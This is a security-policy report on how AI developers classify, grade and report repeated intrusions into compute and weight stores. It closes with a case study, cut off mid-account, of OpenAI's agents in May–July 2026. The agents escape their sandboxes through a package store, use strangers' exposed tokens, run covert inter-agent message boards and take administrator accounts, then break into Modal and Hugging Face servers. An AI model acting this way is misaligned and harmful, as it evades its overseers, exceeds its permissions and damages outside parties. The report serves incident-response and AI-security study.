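# Classifying and reporting repeated unauthorised access to AI compute and model weights

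## What counts as an event, an incident and a reportable incident

Developers of large AI models, and the cloud companies that rent them machines, regularly face attempts to get into their systems. Most fail and matter little, but a few succeed, and some of those end in stolen computing power or a stolen model. Incident classification means deciding which occurrences are security breaches, how serious each one is, and whether anyone outside the organisation must be told. The practice began in ordinary computer security, long before large AI models. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have since added duties specifically for AI developers. Repetition causes much of the difficulty, because a rule written for a single break-in does not settle how to treat a series of small ones.

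### Weights and compute

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's involvement. Compute means the chips, clusters (many machines wired together to work on one job) and cloud accounts that developers use to train and run models.

Training a model costs far more than running it. The American research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids that cost. The thief still has to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and needs to know the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which they may be able to work out from the weights.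 These prices are old by now, but the gap between them still makes weights worth stealing.

Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer cannot take the copy back. Even if the developer changes every password in the company, the thief can still run the model without usage limits or monitoring. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The count is based on press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

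Stolen compute is different because the thief can use it only while the access lasts. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) call the remedy eradication in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current incident guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This means deleting malicious software, disabling the accounts that the intruder broke into and fixing security vulnerabilities. Removing the most skilled intruders may even require replacing hardware. Eradication doesn't recover the chip-hours already used, but it stops further loss. Clusters hold weights too, however, so an intruder who came for the compute may also copy a model.

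### From probing to exfiltration

Security specialists call the full sequence of an attacker's actions a kill chain. Five steps are enough to describe it here. Probing is trying to find or test a way in, without having succeeded yet. Access is getting in for the first time, persistence is keeping a way back in, and control is the power to direct the system. Exfiltration is moving data out of the place where it is meant to stay.

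| Step | Weight store | Training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Someone tries guessed passwords on the storage service's login page | Someone sends requests to the cluster's job manager to see whether it answers strangers |
| Access | Someone logs in with an engineer's stolen password | Someone runs a first command on one machine |
| Persistence | The intruder creates a second key that still works after the engineer changes the password | The intruder installs a program that reconnects after every restart |
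| Control | The intruder gains administrator rights over all the weight files | The intruder can start and stop jobs on thousands of chips |
| Exfiltration | The intruder copies the weight files to an outside server | The intruder copies out a checkpoint, the saved state of a half-trained model |

Probing can go on for months without escalating. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* reports that between February and June 2026, the firm's decoy AI servers received tens of thousands of requests, from hundreds of internet addresses, that attempted no break-in. The senders wanted to learn whether a server was live and which models were available through it.

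The harm occurs at different steps in the two columns. For a weight store, nearly all of the irreversible damage comes in the last row. A compute thief succeeds at the control step and doesn't need to take any data out. An attacker also doesn't have to go through all five steps. Someone with a working key can go from access to exfiltration in one night without establishing persistence. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make copying easier to notice or prevent.

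Signs of an intrusion may be clearest late in an attack, when, as Nelson and colleagues warn, the damage may also be much larger. That is too late to protect model weights, so a developer has reason to treat persistent access near a weight store as seriously as another company would treat an actual theft. European law takes a similar approach to cloud and data centre providers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), an intruder who establishes persistent access to a provider's systems in order to disrupt its services later has already caused a significant incident, even before any disruption occurs. Still, a foothold can be worthless to an attacker. When RAND scored methods of attack, it gave no credit for running code on a random company device with no useful permissions, because that brings the attacker no closer to the weights.

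### Four kinds of intruder

An outsider has no permission to access the system. Outsiders range from lone hackers to state intelligence services, and they do not always attack over the network. The 38 methods of stealing weights that RAND catalogued include bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a job interview.

Insiders have permission for part of what they do. An engineer who is allowed to read weight files for work and copies them for a future employer has used valid access for a purpose nobody approved, and the login looks like any other. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

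Customers with valid accounts count as intruders in this report when they break the terms of use. For example, they might use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, without permission. This copies the model's capability without taking its weights.

The newest kind of intruder is an AI agent, a program built on a model that carries out tasks by operating other software. It becomes an intruder when it uses an account, file or network without permission, whether or not any person wanted it to. RAND's 38 methods do not include an organisation's own agent exceeding its permissions. The European regulation's security requirements define a "user" as a natural or legal person, which excludes agents, but they also call for access policies that cover applications as well as people, and applications include agents.

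### Events and incidents

In their guide, Nelson and colleagues define an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure qualifies.

The guide takes its definition of an incident from a 2014 federal statute. An occurrence is an incident if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, meaning that secrets may leak, data may change or a service may stop. An occurrence is also an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, a law or the organisation's own security or acceptable-use policies.

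The policy half of the definition matters a great deal for AI companies, because a customer who breaks the acceptable-use policy, or an agent that goes beyond what security policy allows, can cause an incident even if no data has leaked and no service has stopped. The word "imminently" allows for attempts that have not succeeded, but the definition sets no number of failed logins at which danger becomes imminent. NIST's glossary lists too many login attempts as an example of a security-relevant event, which is one level below an incident. Each organisation has to write its own criteria for when such an event becomes an incident.

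A draft from the power industry shows what such criteria can look like. NERC's *Implementation Guidance for CIP-008-6* (2019), from the body that writes security standards for the North American grid, follows one kind of action up the ladder:

- An authorised user mistypes a password too many times after the annual password change. This is an event and nothing more.
- An unknown person tries to log in to a default account on a protected system, and the operator finds this suspicious. Now it is an incident.
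- The attempts turn out to come from an outside address and continue aggressively with more passwords. The operator must report an attempt to compromise the system.
- One of the passwords works. The operator must report a successful compromise.

A reportable incident is a security incident that a law, contract or policy requires the organisation to report to someone outside it. Rules differ in what they count as an incident. Malicious software that spreads among ordinary office computers would be covered by NIST's broader definition, but under NERC's scheme it is not a "Cyber Security Incident" if the operator concludes that it was not aimed at the protected grid systems.

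### Three separate decisions

Someone has to decide whether an adverse event is an incident. Nelson and colleagues recommend applying written criteria to what the team knows and assumes about the activity, taking known false alarms into account. Software has to do most of the filtering first, because there are far too many events for people to read.

The organisation must separately decide who inside it needs to know. The guide distinguishes escalation, which generally means more resources or a changed time frame, from elevation, which brings in higher management. In everyday usage, both are escalation, meaning that a matter is passed up to people with more authority or to a higher grade of severity. The guide suggests considering factors such as how critical the asset is, how far the intruder has got, and whether the organisation can recover. Recovery is easiest when compute is stolen and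 hardest when weights are stolen. The team also needs to involve human resources when an insider acted maliciously, and the legal department before it lets an intruder carry on under observation to gather evidence.

Whether an incident must be reported outside the company depends on laws and contracts, which differ by sector, country and customer. An employee who breaks policy by moving weights to an unapproved laptop may cause an incident that goes straight to the chief executive but triggers no duty to notify any authority. A minor outage may not need management's attention but still require notice to a customer under contract. Nelson and colleagues also distinguish formal notification from public statements and from the voluntary sharing of threat information, so a company can be required to report an incident to a regulator without having to announce it publicly.

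The decisions affect each other through timing. Under the European Commission's regulation, the reporting period starts when the provider becomes "aware" of a significant incident, which means it is reasonably certain after an initial assessment. A provider that never finished its assessment would never become aware in this sense. On paper, the regulation prevents this by requiring a timely assessment of any suspicious event.

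### What repetition can and cannot show

A high count by itself is weak evidence, since a server can be scanned a thousand times just for being on the internet. Internet scanning grew from 11 million packets a day in 2015 to 345 million in 2024, according to figures cited in *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (2026). *Illuminating Large-Scale IPv6 Scanning in the Internet* (2022) notes that anyone with modest equipment can scan every IPv4 address in under an hour, and networks of hijacked machines constantly scan these addresses at random. Plenty of scanning is harmless. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) describes a free scanner that academics have used for hundreds of papers and that security firms have built into their products.

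Regular return visits are not much better, because they often come from automated scanners running on a schedule. In two weeks of measurements on IPv6, the newer and much larger internet address system, *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners and Their Adaption to BGP* (2025) found that scanners on a regular schedule made up 14.8% of all scanners but produced 72.8% of the sessions.

Repeated attempts start to show intent when they adapt, or when they come from somewhere a random scan would not. NERC treats random scans from outside as background, but it treats malware on an office computer that repeatedly tries to log in to the remote-access gateway as an attempt to compromise the grid's systems. Even then, repeated attempts can have an innocent cause, as in NERC's example of a program that locks an account by retrying an old password after someone changed it. An AI agent that keeps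 retrying a refused command could have the same sort of fault, or it could be looking for a way round the refusal. The number of refusals will not show which, but the record of what it tried next might.

Repeated incidents can also be a sign of an unrepaired weakness. The European Commission gives this as a reason for adding together small incidents with the same apparent root cause, on conditions that include a set period and a financial loss. An apparent second intrusion may also be the first one continuing. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team which checks only the machines known to be affected may underestimate an incident and leave it running elsewhere. A team therefore needs evidence that the first incident ended before it counts a second.

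Many events may belong to a single campaign, but this is harder to establish because it is a claim about who is behind them. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions against the security firm's decoy AI servers between October 2025 and January 2026, in which the firm's analysts found two distinct campaigns. In one of them, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*, only two internet addresses were repeatedly targeting the exposed servers. These are a vendor's own figures, but they show that sessions can far outnumber intruders.

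Hundreds of addresses may also belong to only a few operators. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026), a study of attacks on one software flaw, found that scanning machines in many countries relied on a comparatively small set of shared servers. It also found that new scanning addresses came mostly from network providers already active in the attacks, which makes a shared provider weaker evidence that two attempts came from the same operator. The consultancy TRC Companies describes two failed rounds of password guessing against one utility's remote-access service, nearly a month apart, both traced to the same internet provider. One persistent intruder could have made both attempts, or two unrelated intruders could have rented machines from the same lax provider.

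Shared servers, tools or stolen accounts link events more strongly than a shared provider does, but a single victim often can't see these links. For example, a customer who finds a single failed login in its logs can't know that forty others found the same one that night. A cloud company can see the link because it can compare events across its customers.

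## How security teams and AI developers grade intrusions

After declaring an incident, a team has to grade its severity. The grade affects how many people work on the incident, how quickly they start, and how far up the company it is reported. Most security teams grade by the damage to services and data. Specialists in protecting model weights more often start with how capable an attacker the defences could stop. AI developers also publish safety policies, which could contain other grading criteria. These approaches can produce very different grades. For example, the theft of a model's weights without any interruption to service gets the mildest grade on one common scale and the worst on another.

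### Damage to services and data

NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, the standard American reference from 2012 to 2025, included three example scales for organisations to adapt.

| Scale | Grades |
|---|---|
| Functional impact | None; low (all critical services still work, but less efficiently); medium (some users have lost a critical service); high (no user can reach some critical services) |
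| Information impact | None; privacy breach; proprietary breach; integrity loss (someone changed or deleted data). A team can choose more than one |
| Recoverability | Regular (predictable time, existing resources); supplemented (predictable time, extra resources); extended (unpredictable time, outside help); not recoverable |

These scales work well for stolen compute. Suppose an intruder runs their own jobs on a tenth of a training cluster for a weekend. The developer's work slows down, so the functional impact is "low". No information leaves the developer's systems. The existing staff can remove the intruder, so recovery is rated "regular".

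Under NIST's categories, copying a model's weights has no functional impact, but its information impact is a proprietary breach and the incident is not recoverable. NIST's example of an unrecoverable incident is sensitive data that someone has stolen and posted publicly, and a developer can't retrieve a stolen copy of its weights even if the thief keeps it private.

NIST told teams to weigh the harm to the business against the effort of recovery. An incident that badly disrupts services but is easy to fix should get immediate attention. When stolen data is already public, NIST suggested passing part of the work to a more strategic team, since a long technical response won't bring the data back. This is sensible advice once a thief has a full copy of the weights, but it would be a serious mistake while the copying was still going on, because cutting the connection might prevent the thief from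 getting the whole model. NIST also told teams to consider the future functional impact of an incident they fail to contain. Weight theft causes almost no functional impact, now or later, so a developer has to consider the future information impact as well.

The proprietary category is also very broad. It includes both a stolen price list and the stolen weights of a company's best model, and the scale does not distinguish between them.

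Repeated attempts don't affect any of NIST's three grades. NIST dealt with them through record-keeping instead. It distinguished a precursor, a sign that an incident may happen later, from an indicator, a sign that one may have happened or be under way. Traces of a vulnerability scanner in a web server's logs are a precursor, while several failed logins from an unfamiliar machine are an indicator. NIST recommended that the file on each incident list any related ones, and that organisations keep old logs because they may show earlier attacks of the same kind. It also warned that a system that has been attacked successfully is often attacked again. A team following this advice would know about earlier break-ins, but would give a third break-in the same grade as the first unless it did more damage.

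Nelson and colleagues dropped the tables when they replaced the guide in April 2025. They explained that the details of incident response now change too often and vary too much between organisations to fit in one fixed document. In 2012 incidents were fairly rare and a team usually recovered within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new guide includes the three old scales among its example factors and adds others, such as the type of attacker. Each organisation decides how to combine these factors, and its scheme can be simple or extremely complex.

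An AI developer benefits from defining its own severity grades because it can give a high grade to a foothold near the stored model weights before anything has been stolen. But grades are then not comparable between companies, since two developers could follow the same guide faithfully and grade the same break-in differently. An outsider who hears that a company had a "severity 2" incident learns very little without that company's definitions.

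### A single score out of 100

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) receives reports from across the civilian federal government, so it needs grades it can compare. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, in effect since 2017, require an agency to report an incident within one hour after its top-level security team identifies it. CISA then has one hour to reply with a tracking number and a risk rating. Reporting is voluntary for private companies, including AI developers.

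The rating comes from the National Cyber Incident Scoring System, which has eight factors. Functional impact, information impact and recoverability come from NIST. The first two have finer grades than NIST's, and recoverability keeps the same four. Location is where in the network the team saw the activity, on a scale from the outer edge of the business network (level 1) to safety systems such as fire suppression (level 7). Observed activity is what the intruder did. CISA's analysts assess the type of attacker, how much other sectors depend on the victim, and the potential national impact.

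*Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, a report on how governments grade incidents, describes the arithmetic. Each answer has a score and each factor has a weight. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* calls the result a weighted arithmetic mean, which means that an analyst multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the products:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈

Here the s values are the scores for the eight factors, the w values are their weights, which add up to 1, and S falls between 0 and 100. S corresponds to one of seven priority levels, from a negligible baseline up to an emergency that imminently threatens lives, the stability of the government or wide-scale infrastructure services. If an incident meets the criteria for High, the third level from the top, CISA suggests that the agency declare it a major incident. The agency must report major incidents to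 Congress within seven days.

US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, an official online calculator, lets anyone try the method, but its settings are notional and differ from the ones the government uses. The numbers in this example are also invented. Suppose that all eight factors have equal weight and that an intruder has quietly copied a model's weights. The team gives 0 for functional impact, 70 for information impact, 100 for recoverability, 60 for location and 90 for observed activity. Nobody knows who the attacker is, so that factor gets 0, and the last two factors get 10 each. The scores add up to 340, which divided by eight gives an overall score of 42.5. If investigators later trace the theft to a foreign intelligence service and raise the attacker score to 100, the overall score rises to 55, even though the loss is the same.

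The example shows a weakness of averaging. If all factors count equally, none can contribute more than 12.5 points, so a permanent loss can't push the total very high when the other answers are mild. A developer could fix this with an override, such as giving any confirmed copying of model weights the top grade whatever the total. This would fit US-CERT's advice that organisations adapt the options and values to their own needs.

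Early scores are also likely to be too low. The demo counts an unanswered question as 0, and US-CERT warns that the score is inaccurate until the user has answered every question. On the first night of an intrusion, a team may know only where the intruder is, and the calculator would give a reassuringly low score.

CISA's measure of potential impact is also poorly suited to stolen weights. It defines potential impact as the national effect of a total loss of service from the victim, which works well for a power company. But a developer whose weights have been stolen can keep serving its customers, and any harm to the country comes from what the thief does with the copy. CISA's descriptions of the priority levels do mention national security and public safety, so an analyst could justify a high grade in words even if the formula produced a middling number.

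According to the OSCE report, the American scheme includes an assessment of whether incidents are connected and how to combine them when judging a campaign. The seven items that agencies must supply include the number of systems affected and the time of first detection, but not a count of earlier attempts. Connecting incidents at different agencies is therefore mostly a job for CISA, which can compare reports from many victims.

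### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Very different kinds of attackers want to steal model weights, and a defence that stops a hobbyist may not stop an intelligence service. RAND's 2024 study therefore defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC) and five matching security levels (SL). The study drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted 38 methods of theft into nine categories, including stolen passwords, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins.

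| Attacker class | Operations in the class | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
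| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions in the world | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. A skilled criminal group is running an OC2 operation when it attacks at random, without much interest in the victim.

RAND asked experts to score each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level at which the matching attackers scored above 1. Incident reporting first appears at SL2, along with logs of all sensitive interactions. SL3 adds decoy systems, a programme against insider threats and limits on how many times one set of credentials can query a model. SL4 adds hardware that restricts how fast data can leave the weight store.

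The lower part of this scale has better support than the upper part, as the experts agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. RAND's published scores represent what it calls the "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a calculated average. RAND also expects known cases to understate what states can do, because the most advanced intruders usually stay hidden for years.

The scores are for a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises when many attackers try. If each of n independent operations has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and n at 20, that is about 64%. Real attempts are rarely independent. An intruder who learns from each failure raises the chance above this figure, and a developer who closes a hole after the first attempt lowers it. A method that looks too unlikely to worry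 about in one incident may still deserve a higher grade when the same system has faced it twenty times.

RAND designed the classes for planning defences. They are harder to use during an incident because the security team can see the technique but usually can't see who is behind it. Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it, so a guessed password could come from a hobbyist or an intelligence service. The technique therefore shows only the attacker's minimum class, which is more informative when few attackers can use that technique. RAND's experts considered eight of the 38 methods feasible only for OC4 or OC5, so a developer that found evidence of one of them would have reason to escalate before any data had moved.

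Grading by attacker also leaves out the damage. A top-priority state operation that reaches only a decoy server does less harm than a teenager who copies a model from badly configured storage. Some exposures don't involve an attacker. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March of that year a configuration mistake at Anthropic revealed information about an unreleased model, and the company also accidentally published source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. A team grading by effect would record both as breaches of proprietary information, but the attacker scale has no entry for them.

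AI agents are also difficult to place because their access and skill may fit different categories. RAND put insiders in OC3 together with criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same. An agent running inside a developer's network has an insider's access, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the best recent models may be as skilled as some of the most sophisticated human attackers. If so, an agent could have the access of an OC3 employee and the abilities of an OC4 team, and a company that had prepared only for disgruntled staff would underestimate it.

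### The level developers have reached

RAND warned that its security levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but others have since used them as targets, including the research organisation METR. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers that draws mainly on the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. One of its risk tiers covers models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks at no greater cost than human experts. In practice, this means succeeding half the time at challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Under the template, a company should meet the SL3 security goal before developing such a model. METR cautions that the template's measures may not be enough for their corresponding tiers.

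*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies identify the internal models that pose more risk than their best public model, such as versions without safety guardrails, and protect them against at least OC4 attackers. It estimates that the leading developers are at roughly SL3 today, which would leave them exposed to attacks by states.

This estimate is one author's judgement and isn't backed by a published audit. Some evidence suggests that parts of the defences are stronger. The essay cites a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic described allowing only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure, and limiting how much data can leave its network. Anthropic enforces that limit in the network, whereas RAND's SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware. According to the essay, there are signs that OpenAI is taking similar steps, but less public detail is available.

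A few advanced measures don't put a company at an advanced level, because RAND also requires every control from the levels below. Training employees about configuration errors, for example, is an SL2 measure. The mistakes at Anthropic in March 2026 don't prove that such training was missing, but they show how a company can have some SL4 protections and still lose information through a problem that SL2 measures address. RAND says only that a system at a given level can "likely" stop the matching attackers, so one intrusion by an opportunistic hacker is compatible with SL2. If a second such hacker gets in the same way, the company's claim to SL2 becomes hard to defend.

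### What developers' policies contain

A developer could publish a policy in advance that defines security incidents, sets out how to grade them and names the people who must be told. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found no published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at the five large Western developers it examined.

| Developer | Framework for reporting serious incidents | Commitment to tell a government about a risky model | Agreement to share threat information with other developers |
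|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | Will notify the US government if a model needs more than the company's second level of protection | Yes |
| OpenAI | None found | None found | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | None found | Aims to share information if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Yes, through Google |
| Meta | None found | None found | Yes |
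| xAI | None found | None found | No public evidence |

The two government commitments in the table depend on what a model can do, so a break-in wouldn't trigger either, even if the intruder stole the weights. The sharing agreement is more relevant because it explicitly covers threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models. It operates through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the institute found it unclear how members use it.

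The institute's comparison also contains no severity scale or rule on repeated attempts from any of the five. It covered only reporting frameworks, though, so a company may still define incidents elsewhere. The published reports it includes mostly concern misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly describe how criminals and state-backed groups have used their models and how many accounts they have closed. Such reports cover offences committed with a model and need not mention intrusions into the company's own systems.

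A company can also have criteria without publishing them. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans with "escalation thresholds", response leads and staff on call, but its published answer doesn't give the thresholds. Its example was the withdrawal of an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering, a safety problem that involved no intruder. The answer also predates the changes OpenAI made to its incident response in August 2026, after its own agents had exceeded their permissions. The Chinese developer Z.ai gave a more specific list, including a threshold for starting an emergency response, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. Both companies were describing themselves, and neither specified which intrusions would count as an emergency.

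Anthropic has changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times. When it announced the third version in 2026, it described the original as a set of if-then commitments: if a model exceeded a certain capability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including safeguards against the theft of weights. In an earlier edition, the company promised to let staff report violations of the policy anonymously to a designated officer. It also promised to develop "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios", but outsiders can't tell from that promise what the procedures are.

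The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. It is organised around a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports, and none of its main headings is about security incidents. An update in April had already strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to information by requiring Anthropic to brief it regularly. The Trust is an independent body with a say in who sits on the company's board. However, if an intrusion happened the day after a briefing, the Trust might not hear about it until the next one.

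OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also grades models by capability. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, OpenAI requires extra safety and security controls for any model that has reached, or will probably reach, the "Critical" level, even if the company never releases it. The essay describes the details of those controls as vague or missing. A model's capability grade can help in grading an intrusion because it shows how much harm the model could do if stolen, but the intrusion grade must also reflect how far the intruder got.

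### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

An intrusion at OpenAI shows how much the choice of criteria matters. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into the company's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. OpenAI did not tell the public or the FBI, and the New York Times reported the intrusion in 2024.

On the older NIST scales this was a proprietary breach, with no functional impact if the messaging system kept working. CISA would place it on the business network, the second-lowest of its seven locations. Neither method gives special weight to AI secrets, but RAND's would, depending on what the messages contained. A thief needs to know a model's architecture to run stolen weights, and RAND considers an architecture much easier to steal than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many employees have to know. The breach was a step towards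 using stolen weights if the hacker learned the architecture of a current model, but probably not if the hacker read only general discussion.

Neither American guide would have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. CISA's guidelines make reporting voluntary for private companies. Under the guide Nelson and colleagues published two years after the intrusion, a company notifies law enforcement according to the criteria in its own response plan, with management's approval.

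The outcome would therefore depend on the company's written criterion. A company that goes public only when it loses customer data would have said nothing publicly about a theft of technical information, while one that calls the FBI about any loss of trade secrets would have called. A company could also decide to call only if it suspected a foreign state, but it would first have to work out who the hacker was. NIST advised teams against putting much effort into identifying even the attacking machine, since this can be slow and futile and can distract them from limiting the damage. A test based on the attacker's identity may never be met for lack of evidence, and a hacker working alone can still sell what they took to a government.

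Each of these criteria would give the same result as before if the same person broke into the same messaging system again six months later and took a similar amount. To treat the second intrusion differently, the company would need a rule that counts earlier intrusions.

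## OpenAI's agents in its own research systems, May to July 2026

From May to July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing repeatedly got past the controls on its research systems. Staff noticed at least three times before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Most of what outsiders know about who noticed what comes from a technical report that OpenAI, the company under criticism, published on August 26.

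The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, many of them without internet access. OpenAI let the agents get the software packages they needed from its self-hosted copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. Artifactory could reach the internet, so an agent that could make it fetch something had a way out of the sandbox.

OpenAI hasn't published the severity scale its responders used. NIST's definition of an incident and the five steps from probing to exfiltration are a rough substitute.

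### The first attempts and the first sighting

On May 8 OpenAI gave an agent in a training run a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. It tried to get Artifactory to fetch the files, but failed and left a stray file in the store. OpenAI mentions no alert that day and no decision by anyone. A strict team could have logged this probing as an imminent violation of security policy, but one failed attempt with no consequences deserved a low grade.

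Four days later another agent left a note in Artifactory, the package store, asking other agents for a file. On May 13 more agents found such notes and began adding their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were posting messages to each other. They resembled insiders more than outsiders in that they didn't need to break anything to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing software.

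Also on May 13, an agent that did have permission to use the internet searched Hugging Face for the missing file, using a stranger's login token that was already exposed online. This meant it was using someone else's account at another company, two months before the breach that made the news. The agent found little, but its use of the account would still be an incident under an ordinary acceptable-use policy.

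By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. On the same day, agents in unrelated research found six more exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to set up a relay on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that relay to the July breach.

Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, whom it told, or whether anyone graded what it saw.

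The two ways of grading produce very different results for late May. No service had stopped and no confidential data is known to have left, so the incident would have rated at or near zero on NIST's old impact scales. But the barrier between the models and the internet had failed, and agents in separate runs were helping each other get through it. That would have justified opening a security incident and telling the people in charge of incident response, even if nobody thought it urgent.

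### The alert of June 27

A month later the agents went much further. On the evening of June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, used a flaw unknown to JFrog to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. Within about 20 minutes they had created two administrator accounts of their own, which gave them persistence as well as control. By June 29 they were also running their own commands on the service.

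On June 27 a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of a port sweep: something inside the research network was checking which services would answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report contains none of its employees' reasoning, and the omission matters most here. One possible explanation is that hacking, such as a port sweep, looks normal during a test in which OpenAI has asked the model to attack software.

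That would excuse ignoring the sweep alone, but the responders had also found a private message board and a route through OpenAI's network. Neither was part of the agents' task, which was to exploit a particular piece of software. OpenAI doesn't say whether the responders had found the new administrator accounts, but even without them, they knew that agents had left the test's boundaries and were moving through other systems. This supported recording a confirmed incident with a high grade and pausing until someone had checked Artifactory.

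Pausing the evaluation would also have caused little disruption. No customers depended on it, and customer dependence is often why security teams hesitate to shut down a system. If the alarm had been false, OpenAI would have lost some research time.

It was also the second observed case of the same behaviour in about a month. OpenAI doesn't say whether the responders knew about the first. If they didn't, they graded a repeated event as if it were new.

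### The outage and the restart

Late on July 4, the agents' constant activity caused an Artifactory outage. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas and add-on scripts that could run commands, and concluded that someone or something had administrator-level control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

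OpenAI had a rebuilt Artifactory online about five and a half hours after opening the incident. It also removed the shared login from new research work and blocked the vulnerable routes. It reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7.

Much of this was good work by ordinary standards, and a team that graded incidents by damage could reasonably have considered the matter closed. An internal service had failed briefly, and existing staff had restored it. The recovery was "regular", the mildest grade on NIST's scale.

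According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at the time that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered. The internal team had seen the board in late May, and the June 27 responders had described it. The leaders repaired a compromised server, but the earlier sightings would have shown them that they were dealing with a group of agents that had escaped its sandbox at least once before and shared its methods.

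The July 5 findings were enough for a high grade even without the May and June sightings, since administrator control and persistent accounts are serious wherever they appear. The earlier sightings mattered for the decision to restart the evaluations, because a company that knew of them would have had reason to wait until it could show that agents had no other way out. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart.

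Rebuilding the server wiped the message board, but OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the later activity during the weeks when the board and the internet access existed. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made agents more likely to use Artifactory this way again. The kind of eradication that Nelson and colleagues describe doesn't remove behaviour that the intruder learned in training.

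### Modal and Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuild. They had found another route through Artifactory, and by that afternoon they also had a new message board, built in a different way.

On July 9 the agents reached Modal, a company that rents out computing power. A Modal customer was running an application for CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym, and had left it open to anyone on the internet. The agents took full control of the customer's container, an isolated software environment, and used it to relay requests to other services and later to attack Hugging Face.

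*OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the platform itself was not compromised, and OpenAI agrees. The event's grade therefore depends on which party assigns it. Modal could record a customer's mistake and no breach of its platform, and a count of platform breaches at cloud companies would omit the event. The customer had intruders with full control running code on compute it was renting. For OpenAI, its own agents used an outside party's machine without permission, which is more serious than anything its staff are known to have seen by July 5.

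The next day an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They took production credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a first command on one server to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

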